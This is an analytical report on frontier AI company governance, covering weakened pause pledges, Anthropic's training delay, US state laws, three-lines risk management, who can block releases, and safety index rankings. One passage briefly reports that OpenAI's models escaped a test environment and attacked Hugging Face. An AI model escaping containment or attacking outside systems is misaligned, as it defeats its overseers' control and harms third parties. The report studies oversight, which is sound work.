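Few organizations have more AI expertise than the frontier AI companies, and several of them promised to stop if the danger became too great. How they later treated those promises is therefore a good test of whether commercial pressure outweighs expertise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to specified dangers. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and several of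 its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. But Anthropic's own documents confirm the change in its case.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic (2026) released a rewritten version without this commitment. The current edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.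 Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed its policy in response to pressure it expected.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until its own are at least as good. But if a rival is close behind and careless, which is when competition is fiercest, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing."

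The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, AI policy researchers at GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent ones. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They disliked the decision to drop the promise at first, but came to prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They still worry that the decision makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. If Anthropic admits a high risk in a report and justifies the release anyway, it probably won't cause the scandal that breaking a well-known promise would have.

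Anthropic's other reason for the change is that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. If its staff concluded that a model had reached a higher level of danger, the company would need very expensive safeguards or even have to pause, so it had an incentive not to reach that conclusion. This is a problem for the view that expertise improves governance, because the pressure affects the experts' own findings. A company could employ excellent evaluators and still get a reassuring answer if a worrying one would delay it by several months.

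OpenAI has a similar exception in its safety framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions, if OpenAI observes them, limit how far competition can weaken its safeguards. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company also argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone," must decide the rules.

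The motives of Google DeepMind and Meta are less clear. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of the four companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do, but doesn't give each company's reasons. Even when a company cites competition, its explanation deserves some suspicion, because it lets the company blame rivals for a decision it might have made anyway.

The same four companies also gradually dropped their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026 and began to seek defense partnerships, according to the institute. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Any bargaining power that scientists and engineers had when Google withdrew from a Pentagon contract in 2018 did not keep the old policies in place. Money is an obvious explanation, but probably not the only one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that authoritarian states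 must not be the first to build powerful AI, and that belief is a reason to work with the military apart from the revenue.

### Evidence that companies can hold back

Anthropic has since given critics of the pressure argument their best example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay and said the company would extend it if necessary.

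Besides the delay, Anthropic has paused model launches and given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

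Anthropic moved more than 100 people from building models to safety work. If they can do useful work there, the company already had much of the ability it needed and had assigned it to something else. That fits the argument that commercial pressure outweighs expertise, although the transfers also show that a company under pressure can reverse such a choice. It is not yet clear how good the transferred staff are at their new work.

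How much Anthropic gave up is unclear. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. However, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits.

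These two assessments measure different things. Lifland estimates how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive, not how much safer Anthropic's next model will be. A company could use six weeks to close a serious security gap without changing when those capabilities arrive. By Lifland's estimate, the 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. But Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and such forecasts are very uncertain.

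Some readers doubted that the delay was a sacrifice. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be a serious deception and that somebody would probably expose it. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's training schedule, the sort of thing embedded evaluators could verify.

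Investors did not treat the delay as a loss either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). If investors reward caution, delay costs less than the pressure argument assumes. But one day's price is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. Some investors may also have been buying because of rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

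Amodei has a more general reply to the pressure argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top." When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This again relies on scientists' bargaining power, which one company encourages them to use against others. Amodei also admits that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

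In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mostly likes the recruiting tactic but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think it will help them get the job. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that Anthropic's competing at the frontier induces others to race towards superintelligent AI as well as towards better safety practices, which is a poor trade if the best practices are still far from adequate. Mowshowitz only partly accepts Amodei's claim to have given up revenue for the company's mission, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't.

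Companies also slow down after accidents. After a serious incident in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic introduced automatic systems to stop suspicious model activity, and Fortune (2026) reported temporary changes in their pace. Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April. In the earlier example, an accident would raise the company's estimate of the chance of failure until waiting became the better choice. If Amodei's account is accurate, the November delay is more unusual because no accident forced it.

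Even so, Anthropic has not accepted the commercial disadvantage of stopping alone. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he favored a coordinated slowdown partly because companies could then gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." The delay also came weeks after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

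### Whether the law changes the incentive

A law could change a company's decision by making it pay for more of the harm, or by making its rivals wait too. Suppose $300 million of the $500 million cost of delay in the example at the start of this section comes from customers who switch to a rival. If every rival had to wait as well, the delay would cost the company $200 million.

| | Cost of delay | Company waits if the chance of failure is above |
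|---|---|---|
| Pays for 20% of the harm, waits alone | $500 million | 25% |
| Pays for 40% of the harm, waits alone | $500 million | 12.5% |
| Pays for 20% of the harm, rivals wait too | $200 million | 10% |

The new US state laws do little of either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Both laws mainly require developers to disclose and report, not to wait. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of the cost of delay in the example.

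The laws have affected what companies disclose. OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Meta and xAI, had published or expanded their safety frameworks as US and European deadlines approached. But Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, so a duty to publish a framework evidently doesn't stop a company from weakening it.

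Disclosure may have indirect effects. If engineers can report a danger without losing their jobs, a company that ignores them is more likely to face bad publicity, lawsuits or angry legislators. It can then expect to pay for a larger share of the harm. Nobody yet knows how large this effect is, since the oldest of the three laws has been in force for less than a year.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits should make decoupling harder, because a company that skips a promised test to meet a launch date would risk discovery. They can do less about promises that a company no longer makes, and a company that expects an auditor to check its framework may even prefer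 to make fewer and vaguer commitments.

Amodei thinks that disclosure is not enough. In June 2026, he wrote that transparency laws and similar policies had "felt like all that was possible." The November essay goes further, proposing that government should be able to block dangerous training runs and releases, and that every frontier company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A common waiting period addresses competition because no company falls behind the others by complying. Lifland, who would prefer a longer wait, estimates that this one would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. However, the wait would not bind Chinese companies, so it could put the US lead at risk. Amodei believes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the lead may sometimes be much shorter.

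The other route is liability, the duty to compensate people for harm. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules but says they are not enough by themselves. Mowshowitz agrees, because "the incentives do not line up." One reason is that a company can't pay more than it has, so if it caused a catastrophe that did far more damage than the company was worth, it would bear only a small share of the cost, whatever a court decided.

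### Telling pressure from lack of skill

Almost every fact in this section could be explained by either haste or lack of skill. Outsiders see the same result whether a company released a flawed system because it was in a hurry or because nobody there understood the flaw. Internal records would be the most direct way to tell which is correct. If engineers reported a fault before the launch and managers released the system anyway, the company had the skill to find it. If nobody reported the fault, and competent outside testers could have found it at the time, lack of skill is the better explanation. Few such records become public, and those that do usually come out after a scandal, so they give little idea of how often experts raise false alarms.

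Researchers could also study times when commercial pressure changes but a company's staff doesn't, such as just after a rival's launch, when the pressure to release suddenly increases. If companies consistently spent less time on reviews in the weeks after a rival's launch than on reviews of similar models at quieter times, pressure would be the likely cause. The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI significantly shortened its safety reviews after releasing GPT-4. OpenAI is unlikely to have become less expert over that period, so pressure seems to be the cause, but the company was also automating its tests, which would shorten a review without making it less thorough.

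A third approach is to see what a company does with extra time. If Anthropic's staff knew how to fix the problems and lacked only time, its delay should produce clear improvements in security and alignment by January. If the problems remain, the extra time was not enough. Outsiders could judge the result only if Anthropic published what it set out to fix or let its embedded evaluators do so.

The fix may also require skills that no company yet has. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, argued that the highest levels of security against theft, such as Level 5 on a scale from the research organization RAND, are not currently possible. A company could not meet such a standard soon even if it hired better engineers than its rivals. It would have to wait, perhaps for years, while competitors carried on, and in that case the commercial pressure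 is so strong because the necessary skills are lacking.

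## The case that authority matters more than expertise

Suppose an engineer finds a serious fault in an AI model a week before its launch and tells a manager. The manager may not pass the warning on, and the executive in charge may not delay the launch. On the third view of expertise and governance, the engineer's knowledge makes no difference unless the engineer or an independent risk function has the power to delay or stop the launch.

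A simple formula makes the claim more precise:

chance that a fault delays the release = chance that someone notices it × chance that the warning reaches the person who decides × chance that this person then delays

The table applies it to four invented companies.

| Company | Someone notices | Warning gets through | Decision-maker delays | Fault delays the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good engineers, little authority | 80% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
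| Perfect engineers, little authority | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Good engineers, strong authority | 80% | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| Few engineers, strong authority | 10% | 100% | 75% | 7.5% |

A company with good engineers and little authority would gain almost nothing from better engineers, because most warnings already lead to no action. It would gain a great deal by letting its current engineers take their warnings straight to someone willing to act on them. But a company with strong authority and few engineers does worst of all, because it rarely notices faults. So authority matters more than expertise only where there is already a good deal of expertise. Frontier AI companies probably have that much, but it is much less clear whether a hospital buying its AI from a vendor does.

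The formula leaves out two effects of authority. Weak authority can reduce the chance of noticing a fault, because engineers who expect managers to ignore them may stop looking. And people with the power to stop releases will sometimes stop a safe one.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide risk management among three groups of staff, called lines. The first line builds and sells the product and manages its risks from day to day. The second, risk and compliance staff, advises the first line but also monitors and challenges it. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how AI companies could use this model.

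A hypothetical company wants to release an assistant to answer bank customers' questions. The product team, which is the first line, runs 10,000 simulated conversations and finds that the assistant reveals another customer's details in 20, above the company's limit of 5. The team adds a filter, repeats the test, finds 4 leaks and asks for approval.

The risk staff then write their own test conversations, some in languages other than English. They find 15 leaks in 10,000, because the filter works properly only in English. They object to the release, and the chief risk officer takes the objection to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. If the risk staff have a veto, the company can't release the assistant until the team fixes the filter. If they can only advise, the chief executive may release it anyway.

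Internal audit has no vote on the release. Some months later, the auditors compare the test records with the reports executives saw, and check whether anyone skipped a required step. According to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the chief risk officer reports to the board on the current level of risk, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust such reports.

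A company can adopt the three lines of defense model without giving anyone outside the product team the power to stop a release. Schuett describes the second line as providing expertise, support, monitoring and challenge, but a company can have all of these and still leave the decision to the people who want to launch.

The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organization followed it. Schuett found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerned internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

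As of 2022, neither the big technology companies nor the smaller AI laboratories appeared to have adopted the full three lines model, although the big companies had internal auditors. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) suggests that a board's audit committee should examine whether the three lines work, using an outside auditor if necessary. This seems sensible because the model has so little evidence behind it.

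### Where the chain breaks

The risk staff in the example found the fault because they could run the assistant themselves. If they had received only the product team's report, they would have seen 4 leaks, one fewer than the limit, and approved the release. This is a common danger when research and governance are in separate departments. Schuett notes that the second line may not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

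Access is not much use to people who lack the skill to interpret what they find. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, people with backgrounds in law, ethics and design often struggled to turn policies into instructions that engineers could follow. Engineers often had no training in explaining the results of a fairness audit to managers or compliance staff. A warning can therefore get lost even if everyone means well.

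The opposite problem arises when technical staff understand the fault but have no say in the decision. An engineer on the product team might already know that the filter fails in other languages. But if the product manager decides what goes into the report and the chief executive decides whether to launch, the engineer can only try to persuade them. If that fails, the company makes the same decision it would have made without the engineer's expertise.

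Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review provides the broadest picture of how often companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. They searched databases in computer science and other fields for peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners, followed citations in both directions, and read all 161 resulting studies themselves, without generative AI. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025, and more than 120 of them mention that responsible AI work gets lower priority.

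The review describes understaffed teams that must work within the product teams' timelines and budgets. Companies assign engineers to model development first, which leaves few to test fairness or explain how a model reaches its results. Leaders often resist this work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Startups have even more trouble than large technology companies finding the time and staff for it.

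Most of this concerns resources rather than authority, and a well-funded team can still be powerless. The review's most direct evidence on authority is that internal boards that review AI systems are still fairly rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process. Deng and colleagues recommend that companies make specific people accountable for the results of responsible AI work and set out how staff can escalate a concern.

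The review gives at least as much support to the view that expertise matters. More than 120 of the studies also reported the lack of knowledge and training described earlier, even among people assigned to responsible AI. The review covered 161 studies, so at least 81 must have reported both problems. We can't tell from the review which problem is worse, and in many companies they probably occur together.

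There are other reasons for caution. The interview studies averaged 27 participants, and people who do responsible AI work may feel that it deserves more support. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written studies that qualified for the review. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applications. The reviewers call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may create different problems.

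Earlier interview studies reached similar conclusions. In 2021, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues examined how a company's structure and culture help or hinder responsible AI work. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues described ethics workers at technology companies who struggled to get attention in organizations centered on product launches. These workers lost useful contacts in frequent reorganizations and took a personal risk when they raised a problem. Since then, according to Deng and colleagues, companies have created more dedicated roles, steering committees and mandatory checks. It is less clear whether the people in those roles can stop anything.

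### Who has the final say

In most organizations, technology executives seem to make the final decision on new AI systems. *When Tech Leads and Legal Follows* (Carbone, 2026) reports preliminary results from an American Arbitration Association survey of 262 senior leaders in the United States and Canada. The chief technology officer or chief information officer had final authority over new AI systems in 57% of their organizations, and the chief legal officer had it in 5%. IT staff contributed to governance decisions in 91% of the organizations, and legal or compliance staff did in 29%.

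Carbone, the association's general counsel, concludes that companies should bring lawyers in earlier. The results also suggest that giving technical people authority is not enough. They already have it in more than half of these organizations, yet only 15% of all respondents said their governance structures worked effectively in practice. Another 61% called execution inconsistent, and nearly a quarter acknowledged a significant gap between policy and reality.

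The published results do not show whether governance worked better or worse where a technology chief decided. A chief information officer may know a lot about networks and software contracts but little about how an AI model fails. A more basic problem with treating a technology chief as a safeguard is that the same person is often responsible for getting the system built and into use. A chief technology officer in that position may have both knowledge and authority, but is not independent of the project. If the third view is right, the power to stop a system has to belong to someone who can use it without damaging their own career.

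Governance staff usually work elsewhere in the organization. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, list the departments with primary responsibility for AI governance:

| Department | Share of organizations |
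|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% |
| IT | 17% |
| Data governance | 10% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% |
| Security | 5% |

Privacy, legal, compliance and ethics departments therefore lead AI governance in half the organizations. The survey probably overstates the role of privacy departments, because the IAPP began as an association for privacy professionals. Together with Carbone's figures, it suggests that lawyers and privacy staff often run AI governance while technology chiefs decide which systems to use. However, the two surveys covered different organizations about two years apart, so they can't show how often both are true of the same organization.

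The full IAPP report also lists what made governance difficult. The two most common answers, at 49% each, were poor understanding of AI and its underlying technologies and poor understanding of the organization's compliance obligations. Fewer respondents, 35%, said the governance function lacked representation at senior levels, and only 10% cited a lack of board support. This suggests that ignorance is a more common obstacle than lack of authority, at least in ordinary companies. But 44% also said the lack of a clear mandate made it hard to report on AI governance, and a team with no mandate has little authority even if the board supports it.

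### Decision rights at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies have plenty of technical staff, so the view that authority matters more than expertise should apply to them better than to most companies. Their documents describe, in varying detail, who can stop a release.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* assigns the review of severe risks to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff. The group receives a report on what a model can do and, if the model is dangerous enough, another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains.

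OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. The framework does not name the members, as Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out, so outsiders cannot easily judge how expert or independent they are. By the grades in the questionnaire on AI governance roles described earlier, the group has an advisory role, not a veto.

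OpenAI's board has more power. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, says the directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding on safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this condition when they allowed OpenAI to become a public benefit corporation, a business with a legal duty to a public purpose as well as to shareholders. The condition should make it easier for directors to stop a profitable release, but they still have to learn of the danger and choose to intervene.

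OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* refers back to the same rules on who decides. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group.

According to its *Responsibility & Safety* page, Google DeepMind has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president Helen King, evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the company's AI principles. The other council deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Its leader is Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist. So a leading technical expert runs one of the councils, but the page describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as advising research and product teams, and does not say that either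 council has a veto.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, devotes about a page to governance. A member of the research organization GovAI complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that the section does not explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Google DeepMind may have clear internal rules on this, but outsiders cannot check whether it follows them.

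Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, oversees the resources for carrying out the safety policy and receives reports of violations. Under the July 2026 edition of the policy, internal experts draft a risk report and other staff criticize it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The policy contains no procedure for resolving disagreements between them.

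Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to keep the company to its public mission, normally receive the report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The board and the trust must both approve it too if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds relatively little to the danger other companies' AI already creates. This is the argument a company under competitive pressure would be most tempted to use, particularly now that Anthropic has dropped its old pledge to pause. It is therefore sensible to require extra approval here, although the two officials might avoid it by making their case in other terms.

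The trust gained some influence in April 2026, when Anthropic let it request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also shares the full reports with at least 200 employees, who will be able to notice if the official version plays down a danger. Staff can report violations anonymously, and complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

| Company | Who reviews the risks | Who makes the final decision | Who else can block a release |
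|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Two internal councils | Not clear from public documents | Not clear from public documents |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, with criticism from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, if marginal risk is a major part of the case |

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives who are responsible for the success of the business make the ordinary decisions about safety. Anthropic gives a safety official a larger formal role than OpenAI does, but formal roles don't fully determine who has power. If OpenAI's leadership always follows the Safety Advisory Group, the group has a veto in practice. An official with a formal veto may never use it for fear of being dismissed. The best evidence would be a record of how often leaders overruled their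 safety staff, but no company publishes one.

A committee does not guarantee that anyone in particular is responsible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 90% for its risk committee, which includes the general counsel and the head of technology risk, but 0% for naming a person responsible for each major risk.

### When companies break up safety teams

An executive who can't easily overrule a safety team may be able to reorganize it. In July 2026, OpenAI split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job. The split came weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment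 and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Other companies have made similar changes. Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in 2023 and said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. In 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI more capable than people, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

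These explanations have some merit. A biologist who works alongside the people training a model may learn of a problem sooner than one in a separate department, and naming one owner for each risk makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with it. But the new owners may report to managers who want the model released. The Next Web also points out that no single team at OpenAI now has a view of all the risks. That could matter if a model were slightly below the danger level in several areas at once.

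In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the level the company calls critical. So OpenAI could still hold back without the team, at least within a few weeks of losing it. This does not settle the question, because the team's methods and former members were still there and OpenAI has not said who made the decision.

### Risk staff without technical skill

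Even an independent risk function with a veto may end up approving whatever it receives. Schuett reports that critics of the three lines model have often found that second-line staff lack the skills to challenge the first line. He also quotes one critique that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is." Several layers of checking can create a false sense of security when each group relies on the others to find the problem.

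Deng and colleagues found some support for this objection in industries where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, including finance, healthcare and human resources. Organizations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave the job to people with the necessary expertise, so testing remained improvised. In another study in the review, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then picked some to justify the model. A risk officer who didn't understand the measures either would probably have accepted the results.

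The usual reply is that a company can combine technical skill with independence. It can hire engineers into the risk function, let them run the models themselves and give them access to the board. Anthropic tries to do something similar with its rules for outside reviewers. Reviewers must have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities. Their organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review cannot have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. McLemore and Mihov's finding that strong risk management limits losses at banks also suggests that a separate risk function can be effective.

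Combining authority with expertise is hard. People who can find faults in a frontier model can usually build one too, so the risk function has to compete with the product teams for them. It also has to keep them independent. Critics of the three lines model complain that second-line staff become too close to the people who make the profits and adopt their attitude to risk. An engineer who spends a year in the risk function and hopes to return to product development has a reason not to upset future colleagues. A company could reduce that problem by offering senior technical careers within the risk function and letting the board, not the head of product, decide on pay and promotion there.

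## Safety ratings of the leading AI companies

If technical expertise makes companies more careful, the frontier AI companies with the strongest researchers should have the best safety ratings. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index allows a rough test. It rated six companies in its first edition, published in November 2024, and nine in its fourth, published in July 2026.

The companies rank in almost the same order on safety as on the capability of their models. This pattern fits the expertise view, but having capable models is not the same as having talented staff, and some features of the index could produce the pattern even if expertise had no effect on governance.

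### How the index works

The institute gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, and five answered it.

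Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The reviewers gave letter grades, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score whether it has four indicators or ten.

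| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

No company did better than C+ overall, and the last three failed. Existential safety was the weakest domain, with a top grade of D+.

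The governance and accountability grade covers only part of what this report calls internal AI governance, since who can approve or stop a model comes under safety frameworks. One of the grade's four indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and the other three are about whistleblowing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Even the best policies included little on how the company should investigate a report or check that the system works. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other attempts to suppress dissent.

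### Whether the most capable companies score best

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Scores are meaningful only when compared with those of other models.

The next table gives each company's best ECI score among models released by June 3, 2026, the last day covered by the safety index. The difference between a company's two ranks is d.

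| Company | Best ECI score | Capability rank | Safety rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 158.3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 155.1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 154.6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 154.3 | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 153.2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 150.7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 135.3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

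Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n companies:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

ρ = 1 − (6 × 10) ÷ (9 × 80) = 1 − 60 ÷ 720 = 0.92

This is a very strong correlation. Randomly shuffling one of the rankings would produce a match at least this close only about once in 1,500 tries.

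The result doesn't depend much on the choice of companies or measures. Arena (2026), which ranks models by users' votes, provides a second measure of capability. On its leaderboard for everyday chat, Google came first and Meta second around late November, several months after the safety index.

| Comparison | ρ |
|---|---|
| Overall safety score and ECI, all nine companies | 0.92 |
| Governance and accountability grade and ECI, all nine | 0.90 |
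| Overall safety score and ECI, without Mistral | 0.88 |
| Overall safety score and ECI, five US companies only | 0.90 |
| Overall safety score and Arena, all nine | 0.85 |

The exact ranks are uncertain because Epoch AI gives a range for each score, and many of the ranges overlap. Google DeepMind's range is 152.5 to 163.0 and xAI's is 148.8 to 161.3, so their order could easily be wrong. Mistral's ECI score is for a model from May 2025, about a year older than most of the others, and probably understates what the company can do now. But Mistral also comes last on Arena, by almost 50 points.

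### Capability and talent

The bigger problem is that capability is only an indirect measure of talent, because a company can build a better model by buying more computing power or better data as well as by hiring better researchers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used roughly a seventh as much computing power to train V4-Pro as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored slightly lower than V4-Pro but took about 50 times as much computing power to train, by another speculative estimate.

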